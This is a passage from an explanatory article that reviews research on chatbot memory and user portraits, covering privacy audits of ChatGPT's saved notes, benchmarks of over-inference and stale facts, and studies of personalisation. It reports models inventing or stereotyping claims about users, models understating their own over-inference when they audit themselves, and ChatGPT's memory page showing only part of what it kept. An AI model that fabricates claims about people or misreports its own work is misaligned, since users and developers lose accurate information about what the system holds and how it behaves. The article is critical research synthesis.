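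GPT-5 marked 84 notes, or 0.7%, as highly sensitive. They came from 46 people and covered matters such as addiction, domestic violence and immigration status. Twenty-three were medical records, including one that named six drugs, most with doses. Two others contained login details copied word for word: a database username and password from a student's homework, and a token giving access to an account's analytics data. Those two notes would have received the top score on the scale that Dash and colleagues used, because the users had typed exactly those words to get help with a task.

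The 0.7% is compatible with the 7% in the smaller study because the two studies counted different things. Dash and colleagues counted any special-category data, so an ordinary mention of an illness would qualify. Garimella's narrower category covers personal crises and the things OpenAI had singled out as especially sensitive, such as passwords and medical records.

Garimella calls the work a "first pass" and says the results may not be fully correct. The analysis took a few hours and cost under ten dollars. He spot-checked the medical notes but gives no general rate of agreement between GPT-5 and human readers. This matters a lot for the rare categories, because if GPT-5 wrongly flagged one harmless note in 200, it would produce about 60 false alarms, which is most of the 84. The examples he quotes do look serious, though. The 65% is less sensitive to errors of that size, so it is a safer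 rough picture of what ChatGPT mostly kept.

### People who never used the account

Garimella hadn't expected to find so much about other people. GPT-5 found information identifying someone other than the user in 703 notes, which belonged to 205 of the 766 users (27%). The notes included children's names and ages, spouses' employers, what colleagues thought of the user, and how former partners had behaved.

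Like Alice's manager, these people have no settings page where they can read the notes, and most will never learn that the notes exist. A note can also accurately repeat what a user said about a former partner and still be unfair to the partner, who was not there to give another version. Comparing the note with the user's messages, as Dash and colleagues did, would not reveal the unfairness.

### What the notes reveal together

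Garimella gives an example of three notes: the user is from Berlin, is a senior data engineer at the software company SAP, and has a wife called Maria who is pregnant with their second child. None contains the user's name, and each alone fits many people. He suggests that someone with all three could probably find the user in two LinkedIn searches. Identifying a person from data without a name attached is called re-identification.

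Each extra fact shrinks the group of people who fit. If the facts are unrelated to one another, the expected size of that group is

matches = N × p₁ × p₂ × p₃

where N is the population and each p is the share of people for whom one of the facts is true. Take some made-up numbers for a country of 80 million. If one person in 20 lives in the city, one in 10,000 has that job at that employer, and one in 50 is expecting a child, only about eight people fit all three descriptions. Real facts are often related, which changes the arithmetic, but a handful of ordinary details can still be enough.

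To estimate how common this is, Garimella had GPT-5 read each person's notes together, for the 577 people with at least three. It rated 83% at medium risk of re-identification and 2.3%, or 13 people, at high risk. The high-risk group's notes included combinations such as a name with a phone number, or a name with an employer, an occupation and a city. The 83% is hard to interpret because it depends on how GPT-5 classified medium risk, and Garimella doesn't report any attempt to identify these people from their notes. The high-risk ratings depend less on judgement, since a name and a phone number together usually identify someone.

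Reading the notes together, GPT-5 also found signs that 13.5% of the 577 people relied on ChatGPT for financial advice and 11.1% for medical advice. It classified 8% as dependent on ChatGPT for mental-health support. These judgements are uncertain, but they show that someone reading the notes could learn about a person's worries as well as their identity.

Deleting a conversation doesn't necessarily delete the notes ChatGPT saved from it, so a user could delete an embarrassing chat and leave its most revealing sentence in memory.

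### Correct facts in the wrong place

Accurate information in a portrait can cause trouble even if nobody else sees it. Willison's led to the unwanted "Half Moon Bay" sign in his dog's picture, and it also spoiled an experiment. He was testing how well ChatGPT could work out where a photo was taken, using an ambiguous picture of his neighbourhood, when he realised that ChatGPT already had his location from earlier chats. He had to run the experiment again.

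The portrait also contained information Willison had never typed. It gave the age of his account in weeks, his phone model and his average message length, and it classed 25% of his recent messages as "good interaction quality" and 7% as bad. Elsewhere ChatGPT wrote that he had explored the carbon footprint of orchestras. It left out that he had only wanted to compare training a language model with sending a symphony orchestra on tour, which makes a one-off comparison look like an interest in orchestras.

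### The newer summaries

Both large audits cover individual saved notes, which OpenAI began replacing in June 2026 with the prose summary that ChatGPT writes through "dreaming". As of early December 2026, no published audit appears to have checked those summaries against what users wrote, and the figure of 77% stated or paraphrased may not apply to them. Repeated rewriting could remove outdated notes, but it could also merge several weak guesses into one confident sentence.

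Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) come closest to such an audit in *FORGETMENOT*. They invented two people and gave each 83 personal details, such as age, illnesses and income, with unusual values that a chatbot would be unlikely to guess. In June and July 2026, they worked these details into ordinary conversations with ChatGPT on free accounts, without asking it to remember anything. They then deleted the conversations and checked what was left.

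ChatGPT's memory page showed 39.8% of the details, and asking "What do you remember about me?" brought out 31.3%. When Jarin and colleagues also asked about each detail separately, the total found by any method rose to 80.7%. If deleting the conversations had really removed them as a source, about half of what ChatGPT had kept was missing from the page where users would look for it. The gap was much smaller for Claude, with 25.3% of the details on its memory page and 31.3% found in total.

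This matters for the two audits of saved notes, because a list of notes may leave out much of what ChatGPT can recall. But it provides little evidence about the accuracy of the new summaries, since Jarin and colleagues measured how many planted facts ChatGPT recalled and not how many false claims it added. Their accounts also may not have had the new system, because OpenAI gave it to paying users in the United States first, and the researchers describe clearing ChatGPT's memory through the older "saved memories" list.

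Evidence about errors in ChatGPT's prose portraits is still mostly anecdotal. One reader who had tried the same prompt reported in a comment on Schneier's post about Willison's portrait that ChatGPT had misdated several conversations, one by a year. The new summaries will probably be harder to audit than the notes, because a sentence in a summary may draw on dozens of conversations, whereas Dash and colleagues could trace each note to the message that triggered it.

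## Claims that go beyond what the user said

To look for over-inference in a portrait, researchers split it into separate claims about the person and compare each one with the user history. Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026), in *The Personalization Mirage*, give every claim one of four labels:

- grounded, if it restates what the user said
- reasonable, if it takes one common-sense step beyond that
- stereotype, if it relies on generalisations about a job or group
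- fabricated, if the evidence offers no basis for it

Stereotyped and fabricated claims both count as over-inference, so

over-inference rate = (stereotype + fabricated) / all claims

The invented portrait of Robin contains eight claims:

| Claim in the portrait | What the history contains | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Wants short answers | A request for short answers | Grounded |
| Is comfortable with spreadsheets | A request for help debugging one | Reasonable |
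| Is a mother in her thirties | Work on a school fundraiser | Stereotype |
| Is helping with a school fundraiser | The same work | Grounded |
| Is vegetarian | A request for a vegetarian recipe for guests | Fabricated |
| Planned a vegetarian meal for guests | The same request | Grounded |
| Runs for exercise | A mention of one run | Reasonable |
| Has chronic knee pain | One question about a sore knee | Fabricated |

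The rate is (1 + 2) / 8, or 37.5%.

Some of these labels are debatable. Asking for a vegetarian recipe is weak evidence that the user is vegetarian, but a lenient judge might call that claim reasonable, which would lower the rate to 25%. The rate also depends on how the judge splits the text. "A mother in her thirties" could count as three claims (a woman, with a child, aged 30 to 39), which would make the rate 5 out of 10. So the rate means little for one short portrait and is more useful for comparing many texts that a single judge has split and labelled by the same rules.

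The labels depend on whether there is evidence for a claim, not on whether it is true. Robin may well be a mother in her thirties, but the summariser had no way of knowing that, and the same guess would be wrong about many other people who help with school fundraisers.

The rate also doesn't account for what the portrait leaves out. Robin chose the longer answer three times out of four, but omitting this doesn't raise the rate. "Wants short answers" counts as fully grounded because Robin did ask for them. A portrait containing only "Robin is helping with a school fundraiser" would get a perfect score of 0% and be nearly useless.

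### Three facts and six tasks

Sun and colleagues used these labels to build MirageBench, which tests what models claim about a user when given little information. It has 150 invented people, each with 15 attributes such as occupation, diet and living situation. The model sees only three remarks from each person. Alex, for example, mentions working as a software engineer at a startup in Seattle, a rock-climbing trip last weekend, and a cat called Pixel that knocked over a cup of coffee.

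The researchers told the model to be "specific and personalized" and gave it six tasks for each person, such as writing a dating profile or describing the person's home. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, acting as judge, then extracted the claims from each response and labelled them. The judge could see the person's full profile, but was supposed to use it only to check whether claims were accurate, and to base the four labels on the three remarks alone.

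Across 12 models and 143,616 claims, the average over-inference rate was 41.6%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest rate, at 35.1%, and Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, had the highest, at 48.7%. Roughly three quarters of the over-inference was fabrication and the rest was stereotyping.

The task made a bigger difference than the model:

| Task | Grounded | Reasonable | Stereotype | Fabricated | Over-inference rate |
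|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the user's home | 15.0% | 27.2% | 19.8% | 38.0% | 57.8% |
| Write a recommendation letter | 12.0% | 39.8% | 7.8% | 40.4% | 48.2% |
| Say what stresses the user most | 22.0% | 38.2% | 9.1% | 30.7% | 39.8% |
| Plan a weekend in a new city | 26.0% | 35.3% | 10.2% | 28.5% | 38.7% |
| Write a dating profile | 34.0% | 37.5% | 4.5% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Choose a $100 birthday present | 40.0% | 32.9% | 8.8% | 18.3% | 27.0% |

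A model can use Alex's remark about climbing to choose a sensible present, such as a chalk bag. But Alex said nothing about an apartment, so models described one using what they associate with software engineers, such as a modern, functional design, or generic details such as "warm lighting, comfortable seating, a few plants". In recommendation letters, models made up leadership and mentoring because such letters are expected to include achievements.

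Sun and colleagues also varied how well the invented people fit stereotypes. Fifty fit them, like a female nurse who enjoys yoga, fifty defy them, like a male kindergarten teacher who competes in powerlifting, and fifty are neutral. The over-inference rate was 44.8% for the stereotypical people, 43.9% for the neutral ones and 37.0% for the counter-stereotypical ones. All 12 models over-inferred less about the counter-stereotypical people than about the stereotypical ones.

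The researchers take this gap as evidence that stereotypes contribute to over-inference. That seems right, since about five of the eight points come from claims labelled as stereotypes. But the models saw only the three remarks, and the neutral people scored almost as high as the stereotypical ones, so the gap may arise mainly because models over-infer less from unusual remarks. One of the counter-stereotypical people teaches small children, knits scarves and has just deadlifted 500 pounds, and few ready-made assumptions fit all three facts.

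### Asking the model directly

The same models did far better when Sun and colleagues asked them directly what they could infer. The prompt included the three remarks and asked for every claim the model could reasonably infer, whether the user had stated it, and the reasoning behind it. The judge found only 0.7% to 4.6% of these claims incorrect, on average 38.6 percentage points below the over-inference rate on the six tasks.

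The two figures may not measure the same thing. "Incorrect" could mean that a claim contradicts the person's full profile, and many unsupported guesses don't contradict it. If so, the real difference is smaller. The direct question could plausibly still produce more careful answers, because it requires the model to justify its claims, and one like "lives in a minimalist apartment" is hard to justify.

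The wording of a portrait prompt can encourage the model to go further beyond what the user said than MirageBench's direct question does. Kirk and colleagues, in the prompt described earlier, asked for "hidden preferences", and Yang and colleagues asked for psychological drivers.

### When a model checks its own claims

After each response, the model also had to extract and label the claims it had just made about the user. This self-audit works reasonably well for deciding which of one model's responses a developer needs to check, but it is misleading for choosing the most careful model.

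To test the first use, Sun and colleagues checked whether a model reported more over-inference in the responses that the judge rated worse than usual for that model. They measured this with AUROC, the chance that the self-audit gives a higher over-inference rate to a randomly chosen bad response than to a randomly chosen good one. Random guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.58 and 0.83, and eight of the 12 reached at least 0.75.

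These scores apply to whole responses. They don't measure how well a model can identify individual bad claims, because the self-audit and the judge split the text into claims differently. On average, GPT-5.5 found about 34 claims in each of its own responses, while the judge found 12.

Models with lower over-inference rates in their self-audits tended to have higher rates according to the judge. Qwen3-8B had the lowest self-audit rate of any model, 13.0%, and the highest judge rate, 48.7%. Kimi K2.5 had the highest self-audit rate, 58.2%, but its judge rate was near the middle, at 43.1%. Across all 12 models, the rank correlation between the two rates was −0.60, where −1 would mean that one ranking exactly reverses the other.

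The most likely explanation is that models differ in how strictly they label. A lenient model labels nearly all its guesses reasonable, so it reports little over-inference. Because it is about equally lenient towards each of its own responses, its labels can still distinguish the better ones from the worse. But when a developer compares two models, the difference in strictness can easily hide the difference in behaviour.

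The reversal is uncertain because twelve models is a small sample. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.90 to +0.06, so there may be no relationship. Much of the effect also comes from Qwen3-8B and GPT-4o mini, which both reported very little over-inference. Without them, the correlation calculated from the published figures is only −0.33. It is safer to conclude that self-reported rates can't show which model is more careful, and that the model reporting the most over-inference isn't necessarily the best.

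### Why the rate is probably lower in stored portraits

MirageBench scored answers tailored to the user, not stored portraits, so its results don't show that two fifths of a typical stored portrait is made up. Some of its tasks also practically require invention. A user who asks "Describe what you think my apartment/home looks like" is inviting a guess. Without that task and the recommendation letter, the overall rate would be about 34%.

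The labelling is also strict. If a response to the weekend request says the user is planning a weekend trip, that claim counts as fabricated, even though the user asked for an itinerary. Sun and colleagues accept that this makes the rate an upper bound for tasks that presuppose something about the user.

The judge seems fairly reliable. One human annotator labelled 400 of the claims without seeing the judge's labels, and the two agreed 95% of the time on whether a claim was over-inference. When they disagreed, it was usually the annotator who marked the claim as over-inference and the judge that did not. If the annotator's corrections held for the whole benchmark, the over-inference rate would rise from about 42% to about 46%. But nobody has checked the annotator against a second person, or the judge against a second model. The judge is also from the same model family as Claude Opus 4.6,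 which had the second-lowest rate.

The biggest question is whether models behave the same way when they write a profile for storage. In *Wiki-Talkie*, Fucci, Bacciu and colleagues (2026) had a language model write profiles of Wikipedia editors from the pages where the editors describe themselves. One of the researchers then compared 50 profiles, ten in each of five languages, with the original pages. The pages supported all 50 apart from a few small mistakes, such as 42 years instead of 45 in one profile and a username mistaken for something else in another.

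This result looks very different from MirageBench's, but the task was much easier. The editors had written their pages to introduce themselves, and the researchers left out pages with no relevant personal information. The prompt told the model to use only what the page explicitly stated and to answer "unknown" when information was missing. In MirageBench, the model received three casual remarks and an instruction to be specific.

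The audit was also less strict than MirageBench. The researcher judged whole profiles, so a profile with a wrong number could still count as supported. MirageBench would have counted that number as a separate claim.

The strict prompt allowed the model to infer gender from grammar but not from names. Fucci and colleagues found that when editors hadn't stated their gender, the model still sometimes inferred it from given names, though it usually relied on gendered words.

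A third study falls between the two. In *Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild*, Li, Zhong and Kamalloo (2026) built profiles from up to 100 posts per person on the social network Bluesky. Their model first turned individual posts into short descriptions, then removed duplicates and contradictions, and then wrote a profile. In the prompt for the first step, they told the model it was "okay to make reasonable assumptions" and gave an example in which someone who had taken 5,252 photos in one night was described as a "Photography Lover".

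Li and colleagues split 50 of these profiles into 1,288 claims and had Claude Opus 4.8 look for a post that supported each one. It found support for 88.2%, and a smaller human check gave 87.5%. Roughly 12% of the claims, or about three per profile, were therefore unsupported. This is close to the 9% of ChatGPT's saved notes that had little or no support in the audit by Dash and colleagues.

These audits used different rules, so their percentages aren't strictly comparable. Still, all three audits of stored text found much less over-inference than MirageBench did, probably because condensing real material requires less invention than describing an apartment with no information about it. A portrait prompt that asks for personality or hidden motives could raise the rate.

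Unsupported claims in tailored answers can also end up in portraits. If an assistant tells Alex that a modern apartment suits a software engineer, a summariser that reads the whole conversation could record the apartment as a fact about Alex. A summariser that reads only Alex's messages is less likely to make that mistake.

### Does a longer history help?

Three remarks are very little evidence, and many real users have hundreds of conversations. Behnam, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested much longer histories in *RealCompanion*. They published conversations between ten real people and an AI companion app, with consent and with names and other identifying details replaced. The histories contain 27,218 messages and cover up to 120 days each.

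For each person, the researchers prepared a reference portrait with 39 fields covering topics such as demographics, personality and areas of life. Language models drafted it, people reviewed it, and fields stayed empty where the conversation didn't support an entry. Three AI agents, running Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-5.6-sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, then read the full histories and wrote their own portraits. They recovered 86% to 89% of what was in the reference, but only 56% to 59% of what they wrote matched it.

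Behnam and colleagues conclude that AI systems "see the person, and then imagine more". That may be too harsh, because the reference portraits are cautious, with more than half of their fields empty, and the messages could support some of the agents' extra entries. The agents' portraits also resembled one another more than they resembled the reference. This comparison alone can't show whether the agents share a habit of inferring too much about people or the reference leaves out things a careful reader would include.

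The extra entries therefore don't give an over-inference rate. But they do suggest that a system can still fill in blanks even with a long history, especially when it has to complete a form with 39 fields. Mistakes can also be awkward for the user. In one example from the study, a companion app has recorded a wrong conclusion about someone who applied for a job, and it congratulates them on the job although they were unsure about it.

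The label on old material can make such mistakes surface more often. When the researchers called ten earlier messages "retrieved memories" instead of "earlier turns from this chat", models were 10 to 14 percentage points more likely to bring up the past, even when nothing from it was needed.

### Guesses that pile up

A system that keeps updating a portrait can add new guesses without removing the old ones. Sun and colleagues ran a small pilot to see how this develops. They took two of their invented people and simulated eight rounds of conversation with each. After every round, the model updated a structured memory with sections for observations, preferences, personality traits, demographics and predictions.

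GPT-5.5's average number of inferred attributes rose from 18.5 after the first round to 125 after the eighth, or about 15 new ones per round. GLM-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.6 also ended with more than 100. The five models that added attributes fastest removed between 0.4% and 5% of their stored attributes from one round to the next.

Some of this growth comes from the experiment's instructions. The prompt instructed models not to remove earlier entries unless a new message directly contradicted them, and to speculate in the section for predictions. The count of 125 attributes covers everything the model inferred, so many of them may have been reasonable inferences. The experiment used only two invented people, so the exact numbers deserve little weight.

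The models' failure to correct mistakes is more telling, because the prompt did allow them to remove contradicted entries. Sun and colleagues found no case in which a model withdrew an inference because of something the user said later. For example, GPT-5.5 noted an "urban professional lifestyle" in round two and kept the entry in round seven, when the user described visiting a big city "for the first time for fun".

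Frequent deletion isn't necessarily better. GPT-5.4-nano removed about 82% of its attributes each round, yet its total number of attributes only went from 14.5 after the first round to 15 after the eighth. It seems to have replaced its memory each time instead of correcting it. A system like that might delete a wrong guess, but it could just as easily delete something the user cares about.

### Claims that were once true

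A claim can be well grounded when the summariser writes it and wrong six months later. The four labels don't reveal this, because the old message still supports the claim. Suppose Robin's portrait includes the correct claim that Robin runs for exercise, and Robin later asks for exercises to do after knee surgery. Robin never says "I have stopped running", but an assistant that suggests a 10-kilometre training plan has failed to take the surgery into account.

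Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026) built 400 scenarios around changes like this in *STALE*. In one, a user says they cycle to work every day and months later mentions a broken leg. The researchers hid both conversations in long histories of unrelated chat and tested each scenario in three ways. They asked directly whether the old fact still held, made a request that assumed it did (such as a maintenance plan for the bike the user "rides every day"), and asked for advice that depended on the new situation, such as how to get to work this week.

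In half the scenarios, the new message concerns the same fact as the old one: a user who lives in Seattle sets up utilities for a new apartment in Portland. In the other half, a change in one fact affects another, as with the broken leg and the commute. The best existing model they tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, gave these shares of correct answers:

| Type of question | Same fact changes | Related fact changes |
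|---|---|---|
| Does the old fact still hold? | 92% | 69% |
| A request that assumes the old fact | 30% | 14% |
| Advice that depends on the new situation | 71% | 55% |

Gemini scored 55.2% overall, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 15.7%. The most worrying result for portraits is that Gemini's score fell from 92% when it was asked whether a fact was out of date to 30% when a request took the old fact for granted. An outdated line in a system prompt may have a similar effect, since it presents the old fact as current before the conversation begins.

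Of the five separate memory systems that Chao and colleagues tested, only LightMem beat the same underlying model with no memory system, scoring 17.8% compared with 8.7%. The other four did worse than the model alone. When new evidence conflicted with an old entry, LightMem's search found that entry in 60.5% of cases, but the system flagged only 3.3% of those entries for updating.

Behnam and colleagues cite similar evidence from HorizonBench, a test with 360 simulated users whose preferences change over time. All 25 models tested disproportionately picked the preference from before the change.

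Chao and colleagues then built a system called CUPMEM that makes the decision when new information arrives, before anyone asks a question. It searches for old entries that the change could affect and decides whether to keep each one, replace it, or mark it as outdated or unresolved. This raised the overall score of GPT-4o mini from 8.7% to 68.0%. Rejecting false assumptions contributed most to the improvement, followed closely by recognising outdated facts. When users asked for advice without mentioning the old fact, CUPMEM got only 32% and 43% right, which is worse than Gemini 3.1 Pro on its own.

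These tests reward inferring that an earlier fact no longer holds, but a system that does this too readily will replace outdated claims with unsupported ones. In another STALE scenario, a user who had settled in Portland later finds a bark scorpion in a boot during a spell of dry heat. The system is expected to conclude that the user no longer lives in Portland, but the user could be on holiday. Similarly, the broken leg is a better reason to stop suggesting the bike for now than to delete the fact that the user likes cycling.

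CUPMEM's "unresolved" label avoids this by letting the assistant stop relying on the old address without inventing a new one. Keeping outdated facts as history also helps. Robin's portrait could say that Robin was running before the surgery, which would remain true whether or not Robin runs again. *PACMI* (2026) proposes a memory system that keeps this kind of history and tracks which entries depend on one another, so that a change can prompt it to reconsider related entries such as restaurant suggestions or assumptions about a commute.

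## Whether portraits capture what people say they want and what they choose

Researchers have three main ways to check whether a portrait captures what a person wants. They can ask people whether they recognise themselves in their portraits, test whether the portraits predict people's choices, or give the portraits to an assistant and see whether people prefer the answers it writes.

A portrait can do well on one test and badly on another. Robin would probably recognise "wants short answers" as accurate, but it would predict Robin's choices poorly, because Robin mostly chose longer ones. A portrait that passed both tests could still make the assistant's answers worse, for instance if it led the assistant to mention running in every reply.

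### Do people recognise themselves?

Sguerra, Epure and colleagues (2025) had 64 employees of the music streaming service Deezer rate portraits of their own musical taste (*Biases in LLM-Generated Musical Taste Profiles for Recommendation*). Three language models each wrote four portraits per person, for a total of 12, using 15 of the person's most-played tracks from the past 30, 90, 180 or 365 days. Participants rated the portraits from 1 to 7 without knowing that five portraits of other people were mixed in at random.

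The strangers' portraits are important because a phrase like "enjoys a diverse mix of music" can seem accurate to almost anyone. Sguerra and colleagues therefore scored each portrait as

recognition = rating − median rating of the strangers' portraits

If a listener gave their own portrait a 6 and the strangers' portraits 2, 3, 3, 4 and 5, the score would be 6 − 3 = 3. Participants generally rated their own portraits higher than the strangers'. The number of days covered made little difference, but the choice of model did. Portraits by Llama 3.2, a small model from Meta, scored highest on average, perhaps because they often named artists and tracks, which some participants liked. (The prompt had told the models not to focus on names.)

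The best model on average wasn't the best for every listener. One listener's history combined nu-disco, Latin pop and reggaeton with tracks such as "Dog Music (Sleeping Music)". The portrait from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, which suggested that the listener used some music for relaxation or as background, got a 7. Llama's portrait, which included calming soundscapes among the listener's interests, and DeepSeek-R1's, which didn't mention the sleep tracks, both got a 4. Perhaps the listener valued the distinction between music they love and music they play to relax or as background, though a rating alone can't confirm that.

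Specialists, whose listening covers a narrow range, gave their portraits higher scores for self-recognition than people with broad tastes did, which makes sense when a portrait is based on only 15 tracks. Older listeners and fans of older songs also gave higher scores. A preference for popular tracks made no clear difference, and women's scores were only slightly lower than men's.

Portraits based on more rap scored lower with all three models, and portraits based on more metal scored higher. The pattern remained after the researchers adjusted for people's usual genres, their age and how specialised their listening was, in case metal fans simply had more focused tastes. With only 64 people, a few rap or metal fans could still account for much of it. A portrait system that works better for some genres would be unfair to people who prefer the others.

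A single rating for a whole portrait doesn't show which claims the person rejects. Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Don't Know What You Want*, had people judge the claims in their portraits one at a time. They built MyScholarQA, an assistant that writes research reports, and interviewed 21 computer science researchers for 90 minutes each as they used it. Each participant supplied five papers that they had written, admired or needed for a project. Gemini 2.5 Pro inferred from these papers what the participant knew, how they worked and wrote, whom they wrote for and what positions they held. The assistant then suggested ways to tailor its reports, and participants chose which suggestions it should follow.

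An automated check with simulated researchers had gone very well. A judge model found that 97% of Gemini's claims were consistent with the papers they cited. The real researchers were satisfied with 73% of what they reviewed, counting profile claims, suggestions and the way the reports followed them. Their four most common complaints about the profiles were:

- terms or details that didn't fit the researcher's field (28% of complaints)
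- features of one paper, or part of one, presented as true of all the person's work (18%)
- conventions of the whole field presented as personal traits, such as "You enumerate contributions" (13%)
- false contrasts of the form "You are X, not Y", when the person was in fact Y (12%)

The second complaint describes over-inference. The third concerns claims like "You enumerate contributions", which can be fully grounded and still give an assistant no information about the person. Participants also rejected some claims as accurate but unimportant, and a comparison with their papers could not have shown which claims they considered unimportant.

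The 73% is hard to compare with the Deezer result because nobody rated a stranger's profile. Participants could also choose papers they only admired, so some claims may have described the papers accurately without fitting the participant. Some participants found the profiles impressive. In an earlier trial with five users, one said the profile "captures exactly what I have in mind but haven't expressed".

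### From recognition to prediction

Sguerra and colleagues also tested whether the portraits people recognised led to better recommendations. They trained a system to match portraits with descriptions of tracks, then gave it 10 tracks the listener had played and 1,000 they hadn't. The system picked the 10 best matches, and the researchers counted how many of those the listener had played. For Llama and Gemini, portraits with higher recognition scores led to slightly better recommendations, but for DeepSeek there was no such link.

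One participant's complaint helps to explain why the link is weak. The listener said the portraits left out carioca funk and Afrobeat, genres they loved but rarely streamed because they didn't know how to find good tracks. Adding those genres would make the portrait more recognisable, but it would hardly help to predict tracks the listener had already played. Even so, this might be the most useful information for recommending music to this person.

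People who preferred popular tracks got better recommendations, but they didn't recognise themselves in their portraits any more than others did. Portraits covering a longer period also tended to lead to better recommendations without seeming more accurate to participants, although the recommendation test slightly favoured these portraits because its tracks came from the whole year.

Sguerra and colleagues suggest that services could write one portrait for the user to read and another for the recommender. This might improve both, but it would weaken the case for using prose, because a listener could correct the readable portrait without changing the one used to pick the music.

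Portraits helped predict people's choices of music, films and books in tests by Spotify and by Wu and colleagues. Choices between two chatbot answers have been harder to predict, and the personas that Ryan and colleagues tested did not improve predictions based on a record of past choices.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Drift*, therefore work directly from choices, arguing that most people struggle to put complex preferences into words. Their method describes a person by giving weights to simple attributes, such as "emotional", "concise" and "technical". To measure how concise an answer is, for example, they compare how likely a small language model is to write it under two instructions: "You are a concise AI assistant" and plain "You are an AI assistant". For attribute i, the score of an answer y to a question x is

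rᵢ(y) = log π(y | x, sᵢ) − log π(y | x, s₀)

where π is the probability the model gives to the answer, sᵢ is the instruction with the attribute and s₀ is the one without it. Kim and colleagues subtract the score of the rejected answer from the score of the chosen one and add up the differences over all the person's choices. The weights are proportional to these totals, scaled so that their squares add up to 1.

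Suppose Robin's four choices gave differences of −2, −1, −3 and +1 for "concise", a total of −5, and a total of +4 for "technical". With only these two attributes, the weights would be

concise: −5 / √(25 + 16) = −0.78
technical: 4 / √(25 + 16) = 0.62

Kim and colleagues start with 41 attributes and keep the seven with the largest weights, positive or negative. The result is a sort of portrait that a person could read, although it gives no reasons for the choices and can't include a fact like "is allergic to nuts". Robin's portrait would show a preference for technical answers and a dislike of concise ones, whatever Robin had said about short answers.

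For one PRISM participant, the method picked the preferred answer in 70% of test pairs after learning from 50 examples. This result can't be compared directly with the lower figures from Ryan and colleagues, whose test was harder. Kim and colleagues also used only six PRISM participants, chosen because each had more than 50 rated pairs. Most people in the dataset have far fewer.

### Do people prefer the answers?

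Kirk and colleagues ran the most direct test by bringing people back to judge assistants that used their own data. In September 2025, nearly two years after the original PRISM study, 530 of its 1,500 participants returned. They had been born in 52 countries. Each compared four versions of an assistant without knowing which was which:

- **Generic:** Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, as released.
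- **Pooled training:** the same model, trained further on the choices of PRISM participants in general.
- **Individual training:** the same model, trained on those choices together with a short code for each person. The code was a set of learned numbers, equivalent in length to ten tokens of text.
- **Personal prompt:** a Llama model whose system prompt contained information about the participant.

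Participants held conversations on four themes: anything they liked, their values, a controversial subject and their emotional wellbeing. For each theme, they wrote an opening message, saw all four answers side by side and picked the best. They then chatted with all four versions for at least two minutes, ranked them, rated them from 0 to 100, and named the most they would pay for a weekly subscription to each. (The payment was hypothetical.)

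| Version | First answer chosen | Odds ratio | Rating compared with generic | Weekly price compared with generic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual training | 31.8% | 1.46 | +5.8 | +$0.43 |
| Pooled training | 28.5% | 1.31 | +4.3 | +$0.33 |
| Generic | 22.0% | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Personal prompt | 17.7% | 0.80 | −3.6 | −$0.22 |

If participants had picked at random, they would have chosen each version 25% of the time. Their odds of choosing the personal prompt's answers were about a fifth lower than for generic answers (odds ratio 0.80, 95% confidence interval 0.70 to 0.92). The odds ratio was again 0.80 when participants ranked the assistants after the full conversation. They also judged the version with the personal prompt the least personalised of the four.

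Individual training did best, but it beat pooled training by only 1.5 points on the 100-point scale. Most of the improvement therefore came from learning what people in general like. Tailoring may have added little because the chats were short and every version was told to answer in about 50 words.

### Why the personal prompt lost

Much of the penalty comes from length. Despite the shared 50-word limit, first answers averaged 262 characters with a personal prompt, 306 from the generic version and 355 from the two trained versions. Every extra 100 characters multiplied an answer's odds of being the favourite by 1.57. A shortfall of 44 characters would therefore multiply the odds by

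1.57^(−0.44) ≈ 0.82

which is almost the whole penalty. When Kirk and colleagues adjusted for length, the personal prompt and the generic version were level on both first choices and final rankings. On ratings, a penalty of about 2 points remained.

Even after the adjustment, the prompt may be partly responsible for the poor result. If personal information made the model write less, perhaps because a portrait said that the person liked concise answers, then the shorter answers that participants judged were part of the prompt's effect.

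The result also does not isolate the effect of portraits, because only some of the personal prompts included one. Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned each participant a model with 8 billion or 70 billion parameters, and a prompt containing either demographic facts alone or those facts plus the person's own statement of how an AI should behave and the portrait by GPT-4o.

The main text describes the differences between the conditions as minimal, and the appendix supports this. The demographic prompt scored 0.9 points lower than the fuller one, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.7 points lower to 1.9 points higher. However, the main text also gives mean ratings of 52 for the demographic prompt and 59 for the fuller one, which would suggest that the portrait helped a lot. That difference may come mostly from the models, perhaps because of a labelling mistake, since the appendix shows the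 70B version scoring 6 points below the 8B version.

The appendix figures suggest that the portrait and the person's own statement together added about one point, and probably no more than four. The experiment can't separate their effects, so the portrait may have added nothing.

A rough calculation from the coefficients in the appendix gives an average rating of about 59 for the generic 8B model, 58 for the same model with a personal prompt, and 52 for the 70B model with a personal prompt. Most of the overall rating penalty therefore seems to come from the larger model, but the experiment had no generic version of that model for comparison. The larger model's lower rating is surprising, and it may have followed the word limit more strictly.

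Outdated information is a less likely explanation. When participants reread what they had written in 2023 about how an AI should behave, 92% agreed that it still represented their preferences. Just under half edited the text, mostly in small ways. People may tend to endorse their own words, but the edits suggest that few had completely changed their minds. The only theme that became significantly more common was a wish for personalised guidance, which rose from 42% to 50% of participants. Many of these people said they wanted personalisation, even though the personal prompt was the version they liked least.

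The answers also did not seem to put people off with crude stereotypes. A grading model with access to each participant's profile gave 99% of conversations the lowest possible score for stereotyping.

Kirk and colleagues used small open-weight models and didn't optimise the prompts, and they expect prompting to work better with frontier models. Hayashi and Shin's results with Claude Opus 5.5 support this, but their users were invented, so it remains uncertain how much a current model with a good portrait would please a real user.

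### What people did during the chats

Kirk and colleagues also recorded which assistant people wrote to first after seeing the opening answers, and how much they wrote to each. These behavioural measures identified the same favourite as people's explicit judgements only about 30% to 39% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from two random picks among four assistants. Ratings and price offers, which both record what people say, agreed 72% of the time.

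A summariser that learned from this behaviour could therefore write a quite different portrait from one that learned from ratings. The behaviour isn't necessarily a better guide to what people want, because people sometimes write more to an assistant when it has misunderstood them, and participants had to talk to all four versions long enough to form an opinion.

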